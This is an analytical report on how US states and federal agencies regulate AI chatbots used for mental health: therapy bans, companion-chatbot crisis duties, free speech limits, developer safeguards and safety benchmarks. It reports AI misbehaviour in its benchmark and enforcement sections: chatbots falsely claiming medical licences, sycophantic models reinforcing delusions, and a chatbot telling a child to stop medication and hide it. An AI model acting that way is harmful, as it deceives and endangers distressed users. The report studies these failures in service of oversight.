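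Utah's law addresses chatbot quality through an affirmative defence, which is a set of facts that defeats a claim if the defendant proves them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* lists some of what a supplier's written policy must describe to qualify, including the role of licensed professionals in development, regular testing, and measures against discrimination. Mondaq's *Utah enacts AI amendments targeted at mental health chatbots and generative AI* adds that the supplier must file the policy with the state's consumer protection division, and describes the defence as applying to violations of the chatbot law. The text in Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118* is more specific, and ties the defence to actions under section 58-1-501, the state's general provision on unlawful and unprofessional conduct in licensed occupations. A supplier with a good policy can therefore defend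 itself against an accusation that its chatbot practises therapy without a licence, but not against one that it sold users' data.

The table compares the rules for companies in the six statutes described in detail.

| State | What triggers the law | Penalty | Who can enforce it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Providing or offering therapy without a licensed professional | Up to $10,000 per violation | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | 1 August 2025 |
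| Vermont | Providing or offering mental health services without a professional | Remedies under the Consumer Protection Act | Attorney general and private parties | 17 June 2026 |
| Nevada | Claiming that AI gives professional care, or supplying a system "specifically programmed" to give it | Up to $15,000 per violation | State health division | 1 July 2025 |
| Tennessee | Representing AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation | Private parties and the state, under consumer protection law | 1 July 2026 |
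| Colorado | Implying that AI provides psychotherapy or equals a licensed therapist | No amount in the act itself | Consumer protection law for companies, licensing boards for therapists | 12 August 2026 |
| Utah | Supplying a mental health chatbot without the required disclosures and limits on data | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation | Division of Consumer Protection | 7 May 2025 |

### California's vetoed bill

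California came close to joining the states that restrict the service itself. Senator Steve Padilla, whose bill was SB 903, was quoted by his office as saying that AI could be a tool for licensed professionals but "it cannot be the professional itself". The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists among the bill's sponsors. These associations have expertise in what can go wrong in therapy and also a commercial interest in keeping it for licensed people. The board's position in the summer was "support if amended".

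The version of California's bill that reached the governor would have barred people and companies from offering or advertising therapy provided by a companion chatbot, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*. Whether that covered a general assistant would have depended on how the law defined a companion chatbot. Therapists could have used AI only for administrative and supplementary tasks. For example, software could have scored a mental health questionnaire, but a professional would have had to interpret the result, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

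LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. He had signed SB 1119, on companion chatbots and children, on 10 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so the veto didn't reflect a general refusal to regulate chatbots.

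Newsom also signed AB 1979 that season. Nonalgorithmic presents it as part of a package that leaves professional judgement with the clinician. On the same day as SB 903, the governor vetoed AB 2575, which covered protection for clinicians who override decision software and responsibility when they do not. A rule that preserves a clinician's judgement helps in a hospital that has bought such software, but it does little for someone who consults an AI assistant alone.

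### Chatbots that claim a licence

California's AB 489 bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using terms in a system's advertising or functionality that imply that its advice comes from a licensed human. The law extends the state's protection of health professionals' titles to these companies, and the boards that license health professionals enforce it. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

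Such a law did not end the practice. In April 2026, the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026) described serious concerns about chatbots that claimed to be licensed doctors and psychologists, and noted that these remained "despite recent legislation". Chatbots make such claims fairly easily, especially when a user or company has asked the model to play a therapist, so developers have to train the model not to make them or filter them out.

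In 2026, Pennsylvania used its existing medical licensing law to sue Character.AI over a character that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. The state argued that this was the unlawful practice of medicine. If courts accept that argument, other states could try it under their own licensing laws without a new AI statute. Character.AI can argue that its characters are fiction and that users create many of them. That defence is weaker when a character tells a depressed person that it holds a real licence in a named state, because someone seeking help might well act on the claim.

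AB 489 and suits like Pennsylvania's offer little protection against bad advice from ordinary assistants. The assistant in the panic attack case never claims to be human or licensed. A false credential makes bad advice more persuasive, but the woman could follow the same schedule for stopping sertraline from a chatbot that clearly identified itself as software.

### Enforcement so far

Companies have reacted to the Illinois law more visibly than regulators have enforced it. Slingshot AI stopped offering Ash in Illinois and told people there that the state had banned apps like Ash while leaving alone the unregulated chatbots it had meant to control. Slingshot has an interest in the matter, and the text of the act doesn't clearly exempt general assistants, but the company was right about the practical effect. A firm whose only product is for emotional support can easily see that the law might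 apply to it, and leaving one state costs less than a test case. The developer of a general assistant can reasonably argue that it offers no therapy, and it would lose much more by withdrawing.

States don't seem to have planned for heavy enforcement. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's final fiscal note for *HB 26-1195* (2026) projects only "minimal" effects on state revenue and workload. That makes sense for a law about claims, because officials can find advertisements with a search engine. Finding unlawful therapy in private conversations would require complaints, test accounts or access to a company's logs. The Illinois department may investigate suspected violations but must hold a hearing before imposing a penalty.

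The fines could still become large because Illinois allows up to $10,000 per violation and its act does not define whether a violation is a product, a user or a conversation. A thousand conversations would expose a company to as much as $10 million if each one counted, but if the product counted once, the limit would be $10,000, which is little to a large developer. Enforcement in Vermont and Tennessee depends less on officials because private parties can sue, so the first ruling on what these words mean may well come in a lawsuit brought by an injured user.

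### The free speech objection

Talking therapy is speech, and the First Amendment limits how far American states can license speech. Friends, clergy and newspaper columnists advise people about anxiety without the state's permission. A law that forbids a company to offer similar advice because it might improve someone's mental health arguably restricts speech based on its content, and courts rarely uphold such restrictions. Courts haven't settled how far a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, but users also have an interest in receiving information, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

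States reply that they are regulating a profession. They argue that licensing surgeons doesn't restrict speech just because surgeons talk to patients, and that therapy, like surgery, can harm people who are in no position to judge the treatment. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection, but accepted that states may regulate professional conduct even when that conduct incidentally involves speech. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld California's licensing of psychologists against a challenge by psychoanalysts.

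The argument that therapy is conduct rather than speech is weaker when the treatment consists only of talking. In Chiles v. Salazar (2026), a counsellor who only talked with her clients challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, and the Supreme Court held that the law, as applied to her, regulated speech. The ban favoured one viewpoint because it allowed a counsellor to support a young client's identity but not to help the client try to change it. A licensing requirement applies whatever the therapist believes, so states have a better case for it than Colorado had for its ban. But they can no longer assume that a court will automatically treat therapy as conduct.

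The breadth of Illinois's law is also a problem. In Serafine v. Branaman (2016), another federal appeals court struck down part of Texas's law on psychologists because its definition of practising psychology covered ordinary advice about life's problems. Illinois's phrase about services that "improve" mental health could be challenged for the same reason. The state could answer that its exemptions for self-help, peer support and religious counselling protect most ordinary advice. That would help its case, but a conversation with an assistant doesn't clearly fall under any of these exemptions.

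The laws about claims are easier to defend because a state may ban misleading commercial statements, and a company has no right to tell customers that its software holds a licence. Disclosure duties like Utah's are also easier to defend when they require only plain facts, such as that the user is talking to AI. Most of the statutes most likely to survive a challenge therefore barely affect a general assistant whose developer makes no claims. To regulate the CBT course itself, a state would need a ban like Illinois's, which would be easiest to defend if the state enforced it against sustained, individual treatment and not against the breathing exercise.

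## Safety duties that apply whatever a chatbot is sold for

Laws on companion chatbots mostly avoid the question of what counts as therapy. If a chatbot fits the definition in California's or New York's statute, the company offering it must have a plan for responding to suicidal users. Nobody has to prove that the chatbot treats an illness or that the company meant it to. Legislators wrote these laws mainly for products such as Replika and Character.AI, so whether the laws cover ChatGPT or Claude depends on a few words in each definition.

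### California: what the chatbot is capable of

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". A system can meet such needs, for example, by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. Because the definition depends on what a system is capable of rather than what its developer intended, a developer cannot avoid the definition by saying that it built its assistant for emails and spreadsheets.

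The exclusions don't help a general assistant much either. The main one covers bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, so it depends partly on how people actually use the bot. Pew found that a fifth of American chatbot users turn to one for emotional support, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that people use ChatGPT only for productivity. Another exclusion covers video game characters, but only if they cannot discuss mental health and certain other topics. The last covers some voice-activated speakers.

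The legislative history is less clear than the text. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's vote, contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products marketed as companions. It also recorded an objection from TechNet, a technology trade association, that the definition still included general-purpose models. TechNet asked whether a chatbot running a mock job interview would be meeting a social need. The disputed words stayed in the act. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) concluded that many general-purpose models would be covered, while the Future of Privacy Forum, in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, expected their status to remain uncertain.

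By July 2026 the view in California's legislature had changed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) states that "general purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots". It cites their memory of earlier chats, their emotional language and a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT could "act like a friend".

A committee can't decide in 2026 what legislators meant in 2025. But the legislature later used the same definition in a second act, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. That act would make little sense if the definition left ChatGPT out. SB 243 therefore very likely covers the main general assistants, although the developer of one with no memory and a deliberately impersonal style would have a better argument for exemption.

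The duties fall on the "operator", the company that makes the chatbot available to users in California. If a deployer builds its own assistant on another firm's model, the deployer is responsible.

### New York: what the chatbot is designed to simulate

New York's law took effect two months earlier and is narrower. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier interactions and the user's preferences, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system that lacks any of these three features is not a companion, because the definition joins them with "and".

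The assistant in the panic attack case remembers the woman's bus rides and discusses her private life. It is harder to establish the remaining feature, that it asks unsolicited emotional questions. If she reports on a ride and the assistant asks how frightened she was, the question arguably responds to what she typed, but if she asks for a soup recipe and it first asks whether she is still anxious, the question is much closer to being unsolicited.

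Even then, New York would have to show that the developer designed the assistant to simulate a relationship. The law also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. This exclusion allows developers to argue about an assistant's purpose, which California's law avoids by using the word "capable". An ordinary assistant probably falls outside New York's law, though a developer would have a weaker case if it advertised its assistant as a friend.

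### The duties in each state

The table uses the text of SB 243 and AGORA's copy of the New York act, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it is AI | If a reasonable person would mistake it for a human, and always to users the operator knows are minors, with a reminder at least every three hours | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day, and every three hours if it continues |
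| Crisis protocol | Prevent suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer those users to a crisis service |
| Publication and reporting | Publish the protocol, and from 1 July 2027 report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | None |
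| Who can enforce it | Anyone injured by a violation, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |

The protocol California requires has to cover what the chatbot says as well as whether it gives out a hotline number. A chatbot that gives the number and then helps the user plan a suicide has not met the duty.

The reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention will include the number of referrals, but this number will be difficult to interpret. A high number could mean that a product has many users in distress, or that it shows the hotline whenever someone mentions sadness. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the act doesn't explain what qualifies. The Forum also warns that companies may need to analyse and keep sensitive conversations to comply,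 which could conflict with privacy law.

### What a referral duty leaves out

Neither state's crisis protocol would have applied to the woman with panic attacks, because she never mentioned suicide or self-harm. If she stopped her sertraline suddenly and became desperate, the duty to refer her would begin only when she mentioned one of them. Until then, a company could comply fully with both laws even if its assistant gave her bad therapy every evening for a year.

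There are good reasons to start with crises. Death is the worst outcome, and a regulator can check whether a company has published a protocol much more easily than it can judge a course of CBT. Requiring a company to show a hotline number is also easier to defend under the First Amendment than banning a type of conversation. But most of the uses in KFF's poll, such as asking for coping skills or comparing treatments, need not involve a crisis. A referral duty also works only if the assistant recognises the crisis, and how reliably assistants do so is a separate problem.

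### Stricter duties for children

California's second act also regulates ordinary conversations, but only with people under 18. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from "attempting to diagnose or treat" a child's physical, mental or behavioural health. Chatbots designed for that purpose and regulated by the FDA as medical devices are exempt.

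If the woman in the panic attack case were 16, this rule would apply to the CBT course and the advice on sertraline, even if the developer had never made a health claim. A prosecutor wouldn't have to prove what the company intended, because the rule covers what the chatbot attempts. The company would not necessarily break the rule if the chatbot gave one bad answer, because the rule only requires reasonable measures. The exception also gives companies a reason to seek FDA authorisation, whereas Illinois and Nevada can bar a product even if the FDA has authorised it.

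Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or discouraging the child from taking health concerns to a professional. By default, a child may use the chatbot for up to one hour per session and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation into the next, with a limited exception for saved chats from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these settings. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess and reduce "reasonably foreseeable" risks to children.

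Under the act, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This duty is weaker than the one described in news reports such as *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), which said that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An operator must also try to tell a parent if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

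This flexibility may be sensible. Most of the young users McBain and colleagues surveyed had kept these conversations secret, and some might stop asking for help if they expected the chatbot to tell their parents. Under the treatment rule, a teenager on a waiting list may also lose CBT exercises that would have helped. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues for parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, but against cutting children off from useful tools.

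OpenAI supported the act, while a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed an earlier version unless legislators made it less prescriptive. In 2025, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and similar behaviour. He feared that this could amount to a total ban.

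The timing of the new act may leave children with less protection for six months. The act deletes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. It sets no date for this deletion, which would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, but the main replacements don't start until July 2027.

### Other states

Ambrose counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced by state legislators by August 2026. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) summarises those enacted by the end of April. Oregon and Washington passed laws on companion chatbots that take effect on 1 January 2027. Both let individuals sue, and Oregon's also requires crisis referrals and annual filings. Nebraska's and Idaho's laws, which take effect on 1 July 2027, cover the wider category of "conversational AI". That term seems to suit a general assistant better than "companion"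 does, because an assistant can be conversational without offering a relationship.

Maine's 2025 chatbot law requires companies to disclose that users are talking to AI but does not require a crisis protocol. The Future of Privacy Forum found that, among the 2025 bills it compared, only those on companion chatbots included safety protocols, so the broadest class of products had the lightest duties. A general assistant that falls outside the definition of a companion chatbot might therefore have to tell a suicidal user that it is software, but not refer them to a crisis line.

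### Federal consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices that applies to most companies, whatever they sell. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The seven included Character.AI's owner and four companies that offer general assistants (Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), so the FTC already did not sharply distinguish companions from assistants.

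The inquiry is a study that accuses no one of wrongdoing and imposes no safety duties. The FTC can publish its findings and use what it learns in later cases, but this may take years. In December 2020, it ordered social media and video companies to provide similar information, and it published its report in September 2024.

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. In 2024, it accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. A company that sold an untested robot therapist could face the same charge. The developer in the panic attack case has made no such promise, but it may have made others. The FTC could challenge a false claim that its assistant recognises distress or keeps chats private.

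A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no claims about its product. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. International Harvester's tractors could spray hot fuel on the driver when someone opened the fuel cap. In 1984, the FTC held that the company's silence about the danger was not deceptive, but that its failure to warn drivers adequately was unfair. A developer that knows its assistant gives dangerous advice on stopping antidepressants, and says nothing about health in its advertising, is in a similar position.

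The comparison has limits. A developer would say the woman could have avoided the harm by calling her doctor, especially if the assistant told her to. The FTC could reply that she had no way of knowing the schedule was wrong. The FTC would also have to weigh the harm against the benefits of free help at eleven at night, although it could narrow the case to one practice, such as releasing a model without testing its advice on medication. Under the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so physical withdrawal symptoms would fit the policy much better than months of unhelpful CBT.

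Private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, and the agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws. Forty-two of them wrote to developers including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in December 2025. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they argued that sycophantic outputs, which flatter users or agree with them too readily, are "dark patterns" that impair people's autonomy. Parents had told them that a chatbot had instructed a child to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide it. The letter has no legal force, but its argument doesn't depend on how a company markets its chatbot.

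### Bills in Congress

Federal bills on chatbots mostly concern children. The GUARD Act, introduced in 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026 in response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

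The House passed a wider package on children's online safety that month by 267 votes to 117. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the package left out a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, which senators consider essential. A Senate committee later advanced four bills of its own, which also address AI chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

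### Attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome ones. As the law firm Nelson Mullins points out, the order can't override state laws the way an act of Congress can. SB 243 therefore remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

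The order directed the task force to argue that state laws violate the First Amendment or interfere with interstate commerce. The commerce argument looks weak against SB 243, which treats Californian and out-of-state companies alike. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on pork from confined pigs. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws but spare those that protect children. Under that plan, California's 2026 act would be less likely to be overridden than SB 243's crisis protocol, which also protects adults.

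Proposals in Congress to override state AI laws vary in scope. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the override would apply to laws related to AI development. A duty to refer suicidal users for help might survive because it concerns a product already on offer, while a duty to assess a new model before release looks more like a rule about development.

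A Senate draft from September would go further by overriding state AI laws, creating a duty of care for AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects different state laws to persist but thinks a federal standard is possible. A federal duty of care could protect people who use assistants for their mental health better than a crisis protocol if it covered foreseeable harm from ordinary advice. If it covered only catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, an override could remove California's crisis protocol without replacing it.

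## What developers know about this use and what their safeguards do

A crisis protocol helps only if a company can tell which of its users are in crisis. OpenAI has published the most about how many there are. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

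The Decoder calculated that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users could be showing signs of suicidal intent each week, and 560,000 could be showing signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and more than a billion by September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The company's safety updates in February and May gave no newer rates. If the 2025 rates still hold, a billion users would include 1.5 million with signs of suicidal intent in any week.

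The other two developers have said less. *An update on our mental health work* (Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes Google's safeguards for Gemini but doesn't give the number of people they affect. Anthropic has described Claude's safeguards in more detail, but without estimating how many users are in crisis.

### How OpenAI made its estimates

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to define the signs it was looking for, and outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. Emotional reliance, for instance, covers possible signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations, but not simply enjoying a chat with ChatGPT. The company then used automated systems to estimate how often these signs occur in real conversations.

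OpenAI's figure for suicidal users (0.15%) covers only explicit signs, while its figure for messages (0.05%) also includes implicit ones, so the count of users may miss people who only hint at suicide. OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that small changes in method can alter them a lot because the conversations are so rare. It also accepts some false alarms, without saying how many, to catch more real cases.

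The woman in the panic attack case would probably not appear in any of these counts. They cover emergencies and unhealthy attachment, so they do not show how many people use ChatGPT for a course of CBT or for advice on stopping an antidepressant.

### The safeguards, from training to human review

Each developer decides how its model should respond to distress, then trains it to respond that way. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming delusions, and notice indirect signs of suicide risk. Anthropic rewards Claude during training for appropriate replies and gives it written instructions at the start of every conversation in its app. Google trains Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs.

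Anthropic states in its suicide and self-harm protocol that Claude is not intended to provide therapy or treatment recommendations. A schedule for stopping sertraline is a treatment recommendation, but the protocol's detection systems are designed to detect only suicide and self-harm. If training failed to stop Claude from writing such a schedule, nothing in the protocol would detect it.

Developers also look for signs of risk during conversations. In the Claude app, a small AI model called a classifier scans conversations for possible suicidal thoughts. It also flags fiction about suicide and requests for help with someone else's crisis. OpenAI has tried to detect risk that builds up across separate chats. A person might describe feeling hopeless on Monday, then ask a question on Thursday that looks harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*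 (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern.

OpenAI reports that its updates raised the rate of safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 39% in tests that spanned several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% increase could be from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes, which could lead ChatGPT to treat an ordinary question as a sign of danger.

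When a system detects acute distress, the developer can switch the conversation to another model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun sending some of these conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Anthropic's protocol and Google's update don't mention a similar switch.

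All three developers refer people in crisis to helplines. Claude's app shows a banner with services from ThroughLine, whose helpline network covers more than 170 countries. Gemini shows a panel from which users can call, text or chat with a hotline, and the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. ChatGPT shows local helplines. Anthropic's protocol describes automated detection only in its consumer app. A company that builds its own assistant on Claude gets the trained model, but may have to add a detector and banner itself to comply with California's SB 243.

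Age measures are weaker than they sound. Anthropic requires users of its app to be at least 18 but only asks them to affirm that they are. It reviews accounts whose owners mention being younger and disables those it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and receive alerts about signs of acute distress. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that these alerts had not worked. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, had found failures in five areas.

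OpenAI also has a version of the alerts for adults. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can nominate a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later finds a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up and asks them to check in with the user. The message doesn't include any of the conversation.

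The design lets people make their own choices, but they have to make them before a crisis. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that someone already in crisis may struggle to set up the feature. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to examine.

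### Why most alarms would be false

A better-staffed team would still face a problem of arithmetic. Suppose that 0.15% of users are in crisis in a given week. Suppose also that a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the people in crisis, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly ignores 99% of everyone else. Both accuracy figures are assumptions. For a million users, the results would be:

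| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or about 12%, are in crisis. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of the people who are not in crisis, but that group is so large that false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than seven to one.

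A company that used the detector in this example and simply counted flagged users would report that 1.1% of its users were in crisis, when the true figure was 0.15%. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is also a plain count of flagged users, its method must have a specificity of at least about 99.85%, because otherwise the false alarms alone would exceed the total. OpenAI may instead have corrected its count for errors.

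Raising specificity to 99.9% would help a lot, because about 57% of flagged users would then be in crisis. But the example assumes that the detector judges each person once a week, and a real one may check every message. If each ordinary message had a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, and the errors were independent, someone who sent 200 of them would have an 87% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Real errors are not independent, because the same person tends to write about the same things. Still, an accuracy figure means little unless the developer says whether it applies to messages, conversations or people.

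The response a law can reasonably require after a flag depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Among a billion users, the detector in the table would flag 11.3 million people a week, about 10 million of them wrongly. Showing those 10 million a helpline banner would annoy some of them and might help a few who were distressed but not suicidal. Calling their relatives or the police would be intolerable, and people who heard about the calls might stop confiding in the assistant.

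Requiring a person to check every flag first would reduce mistaken calls, but at five minutes each, the checks would take about 24,000 full-time reviewers. Trusted Contact avoids much of this work because it covers only people who have signed up, and only when their case looks serious.

Even a perfect detector would have to scan the conversations of the 99.85% of users in the example who are not in crisis. If staff read every conversation that the example's detector flagged, about seven out of eight would belong to people who were not in crisis. A banner is much less intrusive because software can show it without anyone reading the chat or keeping a record of it. A duty to warn someone else would need stronger evidence, limits on what the company stores and, for adults, preferably advance consent.

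The detector would also miss 150,000 people a week among a billion users, so a missed case is weak evidence that a company's detector is unusually bad. Users the system hasn't flagged may still be in danger, and the model's ordinary replies are the only safeguard for those who are.

### How well models respond in tests

In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues published an influential paper, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They asked models questions about fictional people with mental health conditions and found more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. They also gave models statements typical of therapy clients in serious difficulty. Some replies encouraged delusions, which the researchers thought was probably due to sycophancy. Larger and newer models also had these problems.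 Two of Moore's co-authors, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, presented evidence to the FDA's advisers that November.

The models that Moore and colleagues tested are now old, and their successors do better. In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations. It created 157 artificial users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania and had them talk to 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that over 30 clinical experts had helped define.

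GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36% and almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Many of the simulated users were designed to be difficult cases, so these rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more reliable because all were tested with the same simulated users.

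The remaining failures were often harder to recognise. Models still helped with creative writing about suicide or farewell notes when details suggested the user's own life was at risk. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that replies increasingly mixed helpful and harmful behaviour, so a model might urge someone to seek support and also complete the worrying task. A regulator who checked only for a helpline number would pass such a reply.

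*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found a different gap between noticing a crisis and acting on it. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide or self-harm and listed criteria for a good reply to each. The researchers at Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, then tested 25 models. The median model met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%. Models were good at avoiding harmful content (a median of 94.5%) but poor at calming the situation (46.0%).

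Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time. Most of these conversations still offered some route to human help, and only 5.5% offered none. The test left out the banners that developers add in their apps. Transluce had access to the consumer versions and found that, apart from the banners, models were not generally safer there. Banners don't calm users down, but they may make up for some of the missing referrals.

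### Longer conversations

An assistant that responds well to a single alarming message can still respond badly later in a long conversation. In Anthropic's own tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios. For the older Opus 4.1, the figures were 97.2% and 56%, so someone who tested only single messages would have thought the two models almost equally safe. The single messages and the longer scenarios differed in severity as well as length, so length may not explain the whole gap.

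Anthropic also gave its models real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly and asked them to continue. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of those about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles. In a separate set chosen to test sycophancy, it corrected course only 10% of the time. Anthropic attributes the low score partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback, since its smaller model, Haiku 4.5, did better (37%) but could push back too much. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these scores are better evidence of how the problem works than of how large it is now.

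Independent tests have had similar results. Mpathic, a Seattle company, had clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and tested six models with them. Trained clinicians scored the replies, according to GeekWire. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that the models generally handled explicit risk well but struggled with subtle signs, especially of eating disorders, and that their advice tended to get worse as conversations went on. Leading AI companies pay Mpathic to improve their models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such problems exist and that it can measure them.

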